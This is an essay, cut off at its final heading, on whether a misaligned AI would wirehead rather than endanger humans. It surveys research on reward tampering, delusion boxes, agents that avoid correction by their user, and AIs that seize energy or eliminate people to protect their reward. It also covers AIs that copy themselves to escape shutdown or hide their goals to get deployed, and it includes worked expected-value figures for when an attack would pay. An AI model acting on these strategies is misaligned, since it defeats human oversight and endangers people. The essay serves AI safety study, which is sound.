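# Would a misaligned AI simply wirehead rather than threaten humans?

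## The objection and what it assumes

In AI safety, wireheading means that an AI raises its own reward signal directly, without achieving what its designers meant the signal to measure. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Many of the scenarios that worry researchers involve such an AI pursuing a goal so thoroughly that it seizes resources people need or gets rid of the people who could switch it off. A common objection is that a sufficiently clever AI would wirehead instead. If its goal is reward, the easiest way to get it is to change the number that records it. Once that number was at its maximum, the AI would have no use for factories, energy or conquest. It would sit idle, which would waste its owners' money but harm no one else.

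("Wants" is shorthand here. An AI wants something, in this sense, if it chooses actions by whether it expects them to bring that thing about. Nothing about feelings follows.)

### A number and the thing it counts

Suppose a company trains an AI to run a paperclip factory. A camera above the conveyor belt films the finished paperclips, a program counts them, and a computer stores the count and passes it to the training software. The software adjusts the AI so that whatever it did just before a high count becomes more likely next time. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and the numerical score it uses, here the paperclip count, is called the reward. The reward channel is everything physical that produces and delivers the reward. In the factory, that means the camera, the counting program, the computer's memory, the cables, and also the engineer who corrects the count when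 the camera jams.

The company cares about paperclips, but the training software receives only the number. This usually makes no difference, but it matters once the AI can tape a photograph of a heap of paperclips in front of the camera or write a huge number into the computer's memory, because the reward then rises although no paperclips have been made. Reward tampering means interfering with the reward function (the rule that turns events into a score), its inputs or the delivery of its output, and wireheading is the extreme case. *Defining AI wireheading*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes it as taking control of the measuring system instead of optimizing the property that the system measures. According to the post, whether something is wireheading also depends on what people wanted. If two companies had entered their AIs in a contest for the highest counter reading by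 any means, an AI that seized the counter would be doing what the companies wanted.

An AI can cheat without altering its reward channel. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) describes a hypothetical kitchen robot that earns reward for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, so it pours the fluid down the sink. The article calls this wireheading too, but the robot's fluid use is measured correctly, and the fault lies in the designers' choice of what to measure. The broader term, reward hacking, covers any way of getting a good score that the designers did not intend, whether or not the AI alters the reward channel. The objection is about altering the channel, since a robot that has to keep pouring still needs a supply of fluid.

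The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats and to the science fiction writer Larry Niven, who coined "wirehead" in a 1969 story. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds sent short pulses of current through a probe in a rat's brain whenever it entered one corner of its enclosure, and the rat kept going back. Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then described rats that pressed a lever to switch on the current themselves, up to 1,920 times an hour. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, repeats the popular story that some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Olds (1970), *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, reports instead that rats with only 45 minutes a day in which to eat chose the current over food, and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. According to The Next Web, no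 rats died in the original experiments, though a 1971 study did seem to show self-starvation.

The analogy is close for an AI trained by reinforcement learning. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the rat pressing its bar to such an AI taking any action that increases the reward it observes. Hibbard also points out that an AI with no reward signal has nothing that corresponds to the wire.

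### How people have put the objection

The best-known version of the objection is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who named his "Lebowski Theorem" after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It states that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. It also cites an earlier version from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a dim machine does whatever you tell it, while a smart one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or to get out of it.

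A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2* reasons from their own case. They like mint chocolate ice cream a lot, but would not fill the world with it if they had the power to change anything. Their enjoyment comes from a reward circuit in the brain, so it would make more sense to modify the circuit.

*Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a question on LessWrong, considers takeover stories in which an AI rewarded for each paperclip becomes enormously capable and converts the world into paperclips to increase its reward. The questioner asks why the AI wouldn't just increment the number that records its reward. On this view, when advanced AI fails, it usually "bricks" itself, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else. Safeguards around the reward function would only postpone this until the AI became capable enough to get past them.

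The fullest statement of the objection is in *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that tries to present it as charitably as possible. The essay borrows an old dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Hibbard had suggested building machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces and voices and value it. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence built to value smiles would fill space with molecular smiley faces. A believer in wireheading would answer Yudkowsky differently than Hibbard did, by saying that the AI has no reason to convert the solar system when it can feed its cameras pictures of smiles, increment its smile counter, or edit its own source code. On this argument, for any catastrophe you imagine an AI causing for the sake of its score, you can also imagine a way of wireheading that is quicker and more likely to work.

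The objection is hard to fault as a comparison of effort, and experience so far gives it some support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most reported examples of reward hacking are benign, though it goes on to argue that a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe once capabilities are advanced enough. But the comparison covers only the effort of raising the reward. Keeping it high for a year, or for a million years, may take much more.

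Some people have concluded from the objection that a moderate amount of safety work could be worse than very little. The LessWrong questioner ended up at an earlier Alignment Forum discussion of whether hackable rewards might work as a safety valve. On this view, an AI clever enough to hack its reward has no need to become any cleverer, so it stalls before it gets dangerous. Researchers who make reward channels harder to tamper with may therefore be removing a protection. The more careful version is that a system designed without safety in mind may stumble on reward hacking during training, long before it reaches superintelligence, and never get there.

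If a paperclip company's AI wireheads by tampering with its paperclip counter and stops working, the company will switch it off, protect the counter better and train another one. It will do so with or without help from anyone in AI safety, because it wants to sell paperclips. Wireheading might therefore delay the threat, but the same commercial pressure will keep selecting for AIs that don't wirehead, or that do so only after becoming much more capable.

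### Wanting the number and wanting the paperclips

The factory AI described so far maximizes a signal, choosing whichever action it expects to produce the highest number in the computer's memory. It could instead aim for a world with more paperclips. These two kinds of agent may behave identically for years, but they will behave differently once they find out that they can overwrite the counter.

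Say the factory makes 1,000 paperclips an hour, the counter can hold any number up to a million, and an AI that overwrites the counter stops running the machines. The signal-maximizing AI expects a reading of 1,000 if it runs the machines and a million if it overwrites the counter, so it overwrites the counter. The AI that wants paperclips expects 1,000 paperclips if it runs the machines and none if it doesn't, so it keeps them running, whatever the counter would show.

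Tomasik (2014) attributes the difference roughly to when the AI evaluates the action. An AI that judges an action by what its reward code reports afterwards can get a perfect score by rewriting the code. If it instead judges the rewrite beforehand, by its present goals, it sees that the change would stop it from pursuing them, and it would even take care not to wirehead by accident. In a passage that *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes, Steve Omohundro made the same argument about a chess machine that keeps a tally of its wins. If the machine's goal is to win games rather than to raise the tally, it can foresee that a version of itself that just increments the tally will win fewer games, and it will work to prevent that.

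The objection applies to an AI that makes paperclips only for the sake of the number, which is how the LessWrong questioner describes the AI. The ice cream example likewise assumes someone who wants the enjoyment and doesn't care about the ice cream itself. But the paperclip maximizer in takeover stories usually wants the paperclips themselves, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

The same essay sets out a rejoinder from defenders of the objection, who ask why an AI would care about "real" wins when its designers rewarded it for the tally. They add that if it understands winning well enough to turn down every counterfeit, it could understand "don't harm anyone" just as well, and alignment would be easy. The essay's reply is that designers have many chances to get the safeguards wrong and may only need to fail once. A simpler reply is that to turn down wireheading, an AI needs a goal that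 concerns something outside its reward channel, but that goal doesn't have to be the one its designers had in mind. A factory AI that ended up wanting as many bent pieces of metal as possible would be badly misaligned, and it would have no interest in the counter.

In practice, it can be hard to separate goals about a signal from goals about the world. Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, describes an AI whose designers want it to cool the planet but specify a signal instead, telling it to minimize the readings of a set of thermometers. It does this by putting the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. *Superintelligence and wireheading* argues that even an agent with goals about the world may wirehead if some part of it becomes far more capable while the agent as a whole does not.

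### Three claims

The objection comes to three claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The AI wants reward.
2. It will get reward by tampering with the reward channel.
3. After tampering, it has no reason to act against people.

Theories of what training instils are relevant mainly to claim 1, experiments on current models and records of their behaviour to claim 2, and formal analysis of reward-maximizing agents to claim 3.

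The researcher Alex Turner denies that we should expect training with reward to produce, by default, an AI that wants reward. If Turner is right, the objection fails because it starts by assuming that the AI wants reward, and any worry that depends on the AI guarding its reward fails too. People would still have to ask what the AI wants instead.

Theory partly supports the objectors on tampering. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write that reinforcement-learning agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and they propose a different kind of agent to avoid this. But an incentive to tamper doesn't mean an agent will do it, because the factory AI also has to notice that it can tamper with the counter and expect to get away with it.

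The objection's weakest assumption seems to be that a wireheaded AI would leave people alone. According to AISafety.info, wireheading could be benign if the AI then simply stopped doing anything, but a problem if a powerful AI took steps to keep people from ending it. The familiar examples don't fit the picture of a motionless wirehead very well. Tyler notes that heroin addicts have short-circuited their pleasure centres and still need money for the next dose, which can lead to crime and violence. Even the rats stayed put only while the lever was within reach. Olds reports that when it wasn't, they crossed an electrified grid to get to it, and took four times as much shock to their feet as a hungry rat will take for food.

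For the factory AI, the engineer is the equivalent of the grid. The counter reads a million, and sooner or later the engineer will notice and reset it. If the AI's goal covers tomorrow's reading as well as today's, it has a reason to prevent that. The Next Web reports Bostrom's conjecture that a wireheaded AI might devote all its abilities to "reducing the risk of future disruption", and Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne have developed a formal argument along these lines. The AI might instead copy the counter to somewhere remote, or leave the planet with it, if that were easier and safer than a fight.

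The AI would have reason not to tamper with its own forecasts to make itself certain that nobody would ever interfere, even though this would be far easier than defending a computer against the human race. It would make that decision using its current forecasts, so it would expect false confidence to make it leave the door unlocked. The engineer would then walk in, and the counter would go back to zero. An AI could still wreck its own planning by accident, and then simply stop, if it overwrote part of its code without realizing that the code was its own.

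## Formal theory: what a reward-maximizing agent would do

If the AI does want reward, the other two claims are that it will tamper and that it will leave people alone afterwards. Researchers can study both by working out what an idealized agent would do if it always took the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody has built such an agent, and real AIs are much messier. But the objection is also about an idealized agent, so this seems a fair test.

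### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives four idealized agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The reward-maximizing agent's observations include its reward, a number between 0 and 1, so it sets the box to show a 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box and assigns probability *p* to the box being real. Using the box earns it at least *p* per step, and ignoring the box earns it at most 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*), so using the box is the better choice once *p* exceeds two thirds.

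An agent with a fixed goal defined over its observations also uses the box, and so does an agent that tries to predict its observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box, because it learns little from observations it created itself.

So far this supports the objectors. But Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, the reward-maximizing agent doesn't lose its ability to reason or to receive information from the world. It only has to overwrite the reward. They then let the environment change or delete the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that gets no reward, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact.

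That counts against the claim that a wireheaded AI has no reason to act against people, though an agent can survive without violence. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for the agent with a fixed goal to reach safety.

### Two ways to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines when tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent aims at because it leads to more reward. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the factory's counting program so that every paperclip counts as a thousand, from tampering with its inputs, such as taping up the photograph of paperclips.

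They draw causal influence diagrams to find out which agents have a reason to do either. Arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its reward, and circles for everything else that matters. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward, because the agent has to be able to affect the thing and the thing has to affect the reward. The factory's owners want the AI to use the path from its actions through real paperclips to the count. Other paths run through the counting program and through the camera's view, and an ordinary reward-maximizing AI may use those instead. An arrow shows only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that there is one.

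"Current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function, is one way to remove the path through the counting program. An ordinary agent scores a possible future by whatever reward function will be running then, while a current-RF agent uses the one running now. The current-RF agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting the program, much as Omohundro's chess machine judges a change by its present goal.

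This can have an awkward side effect, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with a small grid world of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. The user will correct it if the agent walks over to them, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. Three agents behave as follows:

- An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both rocks and diamonds to pay, and collects both.
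- A current-RF agent that foresees changes to its reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. It expects that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting them, which is a loss by its present reward function.
- A current-RF agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user. It ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

An agent that doesn't want to wirehead may still want to keep the engineer away from its reward function. An agent that plans as if the function will never change avoids this, but it also won't protect the function from accidents. Both results depend on further conditions. For example, if other people can inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) has since turned the idea of judging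 by the current reward function into a practical training method.

Current-RF optimization doesn't stop an AI from taping up the photograph, because today's counting program would give the photograph a high score too. To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's suggestion of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An AI that has taped up a photograph knows it hasn't made any paperclips, so it would get no reward for the photograph.

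In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen objects that this remedy works only in a known environment. The designers would have to write a perfect model of the world for the agent by hand, which nobody can do. Everitt and colleagues think the remedy could work in an unknown environment if the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going and the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That doesn't fully answer the worry, since an AI could avoid such simple mistakes and still have beliefs that its reward function misreads.

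None of this is an argument that the agent would attack people. Everitt and colleagues study incentives to tamper, and one of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. This is the kind of wirehead the objectors have in mind. The closest they come to violence is a warning that an agent built to learn what its user wants might forcefully interrogate the user. *The Veto Variable* (2026) goes further, concluding from this line of work that an agent would treat even the people who enforce its goal as an "environmental variable to be shaped". But an agent can shape people by flattering or deceiving them, so the claim that it would kill them needs a further argument.

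### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) supplies that argument. It starts from a thought experiment in which the designers have solved the problem of what to measure. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1, and the number is always right. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

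After a while, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera records. Both hypotheses fit every past reward as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

To test whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, as The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, so the hypothesis about the box is false. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

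In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the podcast's hosts ask Cohen whether the designers could teach the agent that pieces of paper don't count. The designers might hold up papers during training and press a button that means "this reward isn't real". Cohen answers that the agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Enough measures like this might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like people to look into that.

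### The six assumptions

The argument applies only to "sufficiently advanced" agents, and Cohen's essay explains that this means agents capable of taking over the world if they wanted to. It rests on six assumptions, which in plainer words are:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands what it could gain by learning more and what that would cost, and acts rationally on this.
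3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers want it to believe (the box) and against the other one (the camera).
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that some feat is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at a game, if the game can be won at all.

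The first four assumptions imply that the agent would control the camera. The conclusion that humans would go extinct also depends on the last two, that the agent can take power and that it can beat the people who try to stop it.

Turner's view that training needn't produce an AI that wants reward challenges the first assumption, and whether he is right is a question for the theory of training. Some of the other assumptions have clear exceptions. An agent that has only ever played chess would probably violate the third, since "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second. It considers many models of the world that fit its past observations and judges each plan by the worst of them, so it avoids doing anything very new.

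Cohen estimates the odds that each assumption fails, deliberately making them generous to optimists. The weakest is rational learning, with a 40% chance of failing for at least 40% of very advanced agents whose builders take no special care to avoid the problem. Cheap testing has a 30% chance of failing for at least 30% of them, and the absence of a strong bias has a 25% chance of failing for at least 35%. But a few dangerous agents might be enough for a catastrophe, and Cohen gives only a 10% chance that all very advanced agents of this kind violate at least one assumption.

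The fifth assumption seems shakier than Cohen suggests when he gives it a 15% chance of failing for at least a tenth of the agents. It relies on the idea that if we can't prove something is impossible, we have good reason to think an AI could do it. One of the podcast's hosts points out that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is very hard. A much more capable AI might still succeed, but the argument more or less assumes that it could.

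Other AIs might not do much to help stop a reward-maximizing agent. If they also want reward, the most advanced one can offer to build a helper that secures maximal reward for all of them, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Switching off the original agent would also be less useful if it had a helper, because the helper could keep guarding the reward channel of the agent's computer after the power is cut.

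### From the camera to the power supply

Suppose the agent controls what the camera sees and shows it a 1. One of the hosts suggests that the agent could then seal itself in with its pieces of paper, and Cohen asks what happens if a comet comes. According to The Conversation, the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so it would compete with us for every joule on Earth. On this argument, people would starve even if the agent didn't hate them and they had no intention of touching the camera, because they need some of that energy to grow food.

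This assumes that the agent loses nothing it cares about by using energy. Cohen replies that people intuitively see spending energy as bad, but that it is unclear how to build that intuition into an agent that picks actions only to maximize reward.

The agent has to decide whether to move against people long before it needs all the energy on Earth. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI has overwritten its reward counter and receives 1 a year until someone or something interferes. If the risk of interference is 1% a year, it can expect a total of 100. Most of that risk comes from people. Without them, the risk would be 0.1% a year, from floods and worn-out hardware, and the expected total would be 1,000. The AI can try to remove the human threat, but it gets nothing if the attempt fails. At a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, the same as doing nothing. If the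 chance is any higher, the AI does better by trying.

Now suppose the AI cares less about the distant future, so each year's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous year's. It can expect a total reward of about 9.2 if it leaves people alone and about 9.9 if it succeeds in getting rid of the threat, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 93%. If the factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the required chance is about 55%.

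The result also depends on how much of a threat people are. If they hardly ever interfered, and the yearly risk was 0.11% to begin with, an AI that counts all years equally could expect about 909 years by doing nothing. It would then need a 91% chance of success to justify acting against people. But a company that built an AI to make paperclips would not leave it running for 900 years if it wireheaded instead.

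The AI could also lower the risk by escaping rather than fighting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions that an AI with hacking skills could copy itself to many computers across the internet, which would make it much harder to switch off.

In the interview, Cohen doubts that the argument works for AIs that can't take over the world, because people would shut them down as soon as they did anything that looked bad. These AIs therefore have a good reason to behave, and the theory doesn't predict small rebellions from them.

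### Editing the forecast and capping the reward

The factory AI had no reason to tamper with its own forecasts, because it would judge that plan using its current forecasts. In the illustration, editing the forecast would leave the risk at 1% a year and the total at 100. Asked whether an agent could erase its memories of low reward, Cohen gives a similar answer, that no hypothesis consistent with the agent's past observations predicts that erasing them would raise its reward.

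Hacking the memory cell that holds the reward does raise its value. But the AI would still expect someone to shut it down the next day, so Cohen thinks it would also need to take over the world.

An AI that already gets the maximum reward would still have a reason to act, because it could raise the probability of keeping that reward. This answers the objection that a capped reward would satisfy the AI. The reward is already capped in both the magic box example and the illustration with a reward of 1 a year. Cohen says that an agent would cut its risk of losing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million if it could.

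A cap on reward may help more than this reply suggests. Cohen also says that an agent almost sure of maximal reward forever would become wary of doing anything unprecedented, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. A war against all of humanity would also be unprecedented. An AI with only a one-in-a-million risk of losing its reward should attack only if the attack is less likely than that to make it lose the reward. The capped-reward objection therefore has some force against attacks that might fail, but none if the AI is so far ahead of us that it can be practically certain of winning, and those are the AIs that Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

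### Agents that don't look far ahead

The clearest exception in the theory is a myopic agent, which cares only about reward in the near future. If it cares about only the next five rewards, even the test with the piece of paper may use up too much of the time it cares about, so the fourth assumption can fail. It also gains little from a fortress that takes years to build. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares only about the next hour taking over the world.

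A limit on the agent's horizon may fail if it depends on a physical clock. An AI that maximizes its reward until a timer goes off might find that it can break the timer in an hour and a half, so whether the limit holds depends on how long the timer takes to break. Cohen has proposed locking the AI and its human operator in a sealed room together. The AI would maximize only the reward it gets before the operator leaves, and any sign of a leak would end the session early. It might still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved reward, but it would have no reason to make the operator do anything outside afterwards.

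Many companies will want AIs that plan for longer than an hour. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), the abstract of a March talk, restates the argument more modestly. Training agents to maximize long-term reward gives them an incentive to secure complete control over their reward "if they can confidently do so", and complete control requires blocking human control. Cohen lists myopia, pessimism and imitation of humans as solutions, but says they appear to unavoidably make a system less capable. Developers who used them would fall behind those who didn't, so Cohen thinks we will need international coordination.

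## Theory of training: whether an AI would want reward, and how much

The agents in the formal work want reward because researchers defined them that way. Developers don't define a real AI's goals directly, so what it wants depends on how training shaped it. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training probably won't produce an AI that mainly wants reward.

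Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The wireheading objection applies only to AIs of this kind, such as the signal-maximizing factory AI.

### What reward strengthens

Turner's first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that seeing friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was close. None of those thoughts was about reward, so the person doesn't want reward any more than before. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought, and enough evenings like this could lead to wireheading.

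The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash when the button is pressed, so the press strengthens rules like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". If the robot later learned what the button does, it could predict that pressing it would make it more likely to press it again. Turner asks why it would want that, since it has never done anything for the sake of the button. It could also foresee that it would stop putting trash away, which is the reasoning Omohundro gave to the chess machine. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for a similar reason, because they care about things like their dogs and would stop caring about them if they wireheaded.

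The robot might still hit the button by accident early in training, which would make it hit the button more often. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing it would do. So the argument depends on the robot learning to care about trash before it discovers the button.

### Selection and convergence

Turner disputes the common argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that care about that above all. Selection also can't distinguish between things that always occur together. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for wanting to reach red objects as for wanting reward.

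This reply is strongest when the grader, the person or program that assigns the score, makes no mistakes. If the factory's camera counts some broken paperclips as good, an AI that aims at the count will score better than one that aims at good paperclips, and training will favour it. But training could still produce an AI that wants to make whatever the camera counts, and that AI would have no use for a count of a million written directly into the computer's memory.

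Another argument relies on convergence theorems, which prove that under certain conditions a learning algorithm will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, its value would spread back through the table until you set off to get it. Turner points out that real learning doesn't necessarily lead anyone to do this. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real AIs don't explore that thoroughly. A theorem that assumes such thorough exploration therefore doesn't show that a real AI will discover wireheading.

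### Where the argument applies

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's analysis to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods make actions that came before a high reward more likely, without building a separate model of the world to plan with. The essay makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Turner says that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is something like a constant. That is close to Cohen's conclusion about reward-maximizing agents, but Turner doesn't think that training makes real systems resemble AIXI.

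Turner made a larger amendment in 2025. In the original essay, he had asked why a robot would think about reward early in its training. A robot working in a blue room could just as well think about the blue walls, and nobody expects it to end up wanting those. But a language model has already read about AIs that want reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can think "this will get me reward" from the start, and training can strengthen that thought. Turner now accepts this and considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

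This seems to me a bigger concession than the prediction suggests. The comparison with blue walls made the desire for reward look like an arbitrary guess, but it doesn't work for the kind of AI that companies mostly build.

### Cohen's and Gwern's answers

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen answers that an AI can't be good at unfamiliar tasks without working out where reward comes from. An AI that only plays chess can get plenty of reward by trying to win at chess. But suppose an AI has to play one new video game after another, 50 times each. At first it doesn't know what counts as success in a game, so it has to try things, see what raises the reward, and do more of that. Cohen calls this deliberately optimizing reward, and expects an AI that found the strategy useful in new games to try it elsewhere. Turner's view challenges the first of the six assumptions,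 but Cohen gives only a 10% chance that this assumption fails for at least 5% of very advanced agents.

The video games show that a capable AI has to be able to track reward, but not that it wants reward for its own sake. A new employee watches the boss's reactions to learn what the job involves, and may still care more about the job than about the reactions. Whether an AI comes to want reward itself probably depends on how often chasing the score gets more reward than doing the task.

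Turner also uses humans as evidence, since we learn from reward but mostly don't chase it. Cohen objects that this would tell us something about AIs only if humans got all of their goals from reward. Many people remember being attracted to others before anyone had touched them romantically, so they can't have learned that from past rewards. Cohen suspects that we also have instincts against cheating our own reward system, which could be why chewing food and spitting it out when full seems disgusting and pointless. An AI that started from nothing would have no such instincts, but a language model has already learned about reward, and everything else people care about, from text.

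Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks Turner's argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems. Even a simple training method can produce a network that pursues reward flexibly. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a basic network that receives no information learns to pull the left one. When the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until more training slowly undoes the habit. A second network has a memory, receives a record of its past rewards, and is trained while the reward moves back and forth. Even after its training has ended, it may respond to a switch by pulling the wrong lever five times and then changing over. Gwern thinks humans and language models are more like the second network.

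That network clearly responds to reward. But its task is also to pull the lever that gives reward, so the example can't show whether it would choose the reward or the task if they conflicted. Gwern accepts that there is no firm rule, and that simple methods can produce AIs that optimize reward while more sophisticated ones can produce AIs that don't. Turner has replied that the essay's lesson extends beyond the methods it analyzed, and that the exceptions are systems like AIXI, which get most of their power from explicitly searching for high reward.

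The dispute has continued in the comments on Turner's essay. Turner describes challenging Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who had told a workshop that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers and cited the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. One commenter suggested that the two were talking about different things, because the training process searches for high reward whatever the trained AI wants. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant the trained AI. Olli Järviniemi praised the essay in a review, withdrew the review, and later restored it with a clarification. Järviniemi thinks that reward-seeking of various kinds is very likely, and that this is compatible with Turner's basic point that it isn't true by definition that trained AIs seek reward. I think the argument supports about the same conclusion on claim 1.

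### If the AI wants something else

If Turner is right, an AI has no reason to wirehead or to guard its reward as an end in itself. A robot that wants trash put away would keep working, and it would have instrumental reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that an AI would probably want to control the button to make sure nobody used it to change its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The agent that kept away from its user so that it could go on collecting rocks had the same motive. It may not matter much to the engineer who comes to reset the counter whether the AI is protecting its reward or its values.

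The danger from such an AI depends on what it wants and how far ahead it plans. A robot that only wants one room tidy today has little use for power. Turner later expected that the most important AIs would be language models with tools, and that the models themselves would not be agents with their own goals. That would weaken both the objection and the usual reply to it.

### Wanting to do well

An AI could also want something in between reward itself and an unrelated goal such as making paperclips. Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes fitness-seekers as AIs that want to do well in training, in evaluations, or in whatever process a company uses to choose its AIs. Reward-seekers, whose choices depend on what they believe will earn reward, are one kind of fitness-seeker.

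Mallen takes them seriously for two reasons. A single goal like scoring well is useful in every training task, so training keeps strengthening it. Pursuing that goal also takes less reasoning than scheming. A schemer does well in training in order to gain power later for some long-term goal. If the long-term goal never changes what the AI does during training, the thought of it may disappear and leave only the desire to do well. Mallen doesn't think this is certain, and training could also produce a mix of narrower drives, which is closer to what Turner expects. Researchers have begun to measure the tendency to pursue high scores. OpenAI, for example, makes a model choose between a grader's preferences and those of another authority.

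Mallen distinguishes three main kinds of fitness-seeker:

- One wants reward on the current episode. An episode is one self-contained run of a task in training, at the end of which the software totals the reward. If each shift at the factory is an episode, this AI wants a high count for this shift.
- Another wants a high return on its current action, which means the reward that follows from that action onwards.
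- A third wants influence in deployment, the period in which a company puts an AI to work. It will give up reward if that helps it to get chosen.

The return on an action at step *t* is *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ and so on, where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. If three steps bring rewards of 1, 0 and 4, and γ is 0.5, the returns are 2, 2 and 4. The third action gets no credit for the reward of 1 because that reward came before it. If all the reward arrives at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and the first two kinds of AI behave identically.

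Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers offer an AI full control of its own training in an isolated container and see whether it wireheads by setting its reward to the maximum. An AI that wants only reward on the current episode should accept if it believes the offer, even if it knows that the company will then refuse to deploy it. But an AI that wants influence in deployment should decline and hide what it wants.

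So the paperclip company is worse off than it first seemed. If it keeps getting rid of AIs that wirehead, it may end up with one that avoids wireheading because it wants to stay in use.

### This episode or every episode

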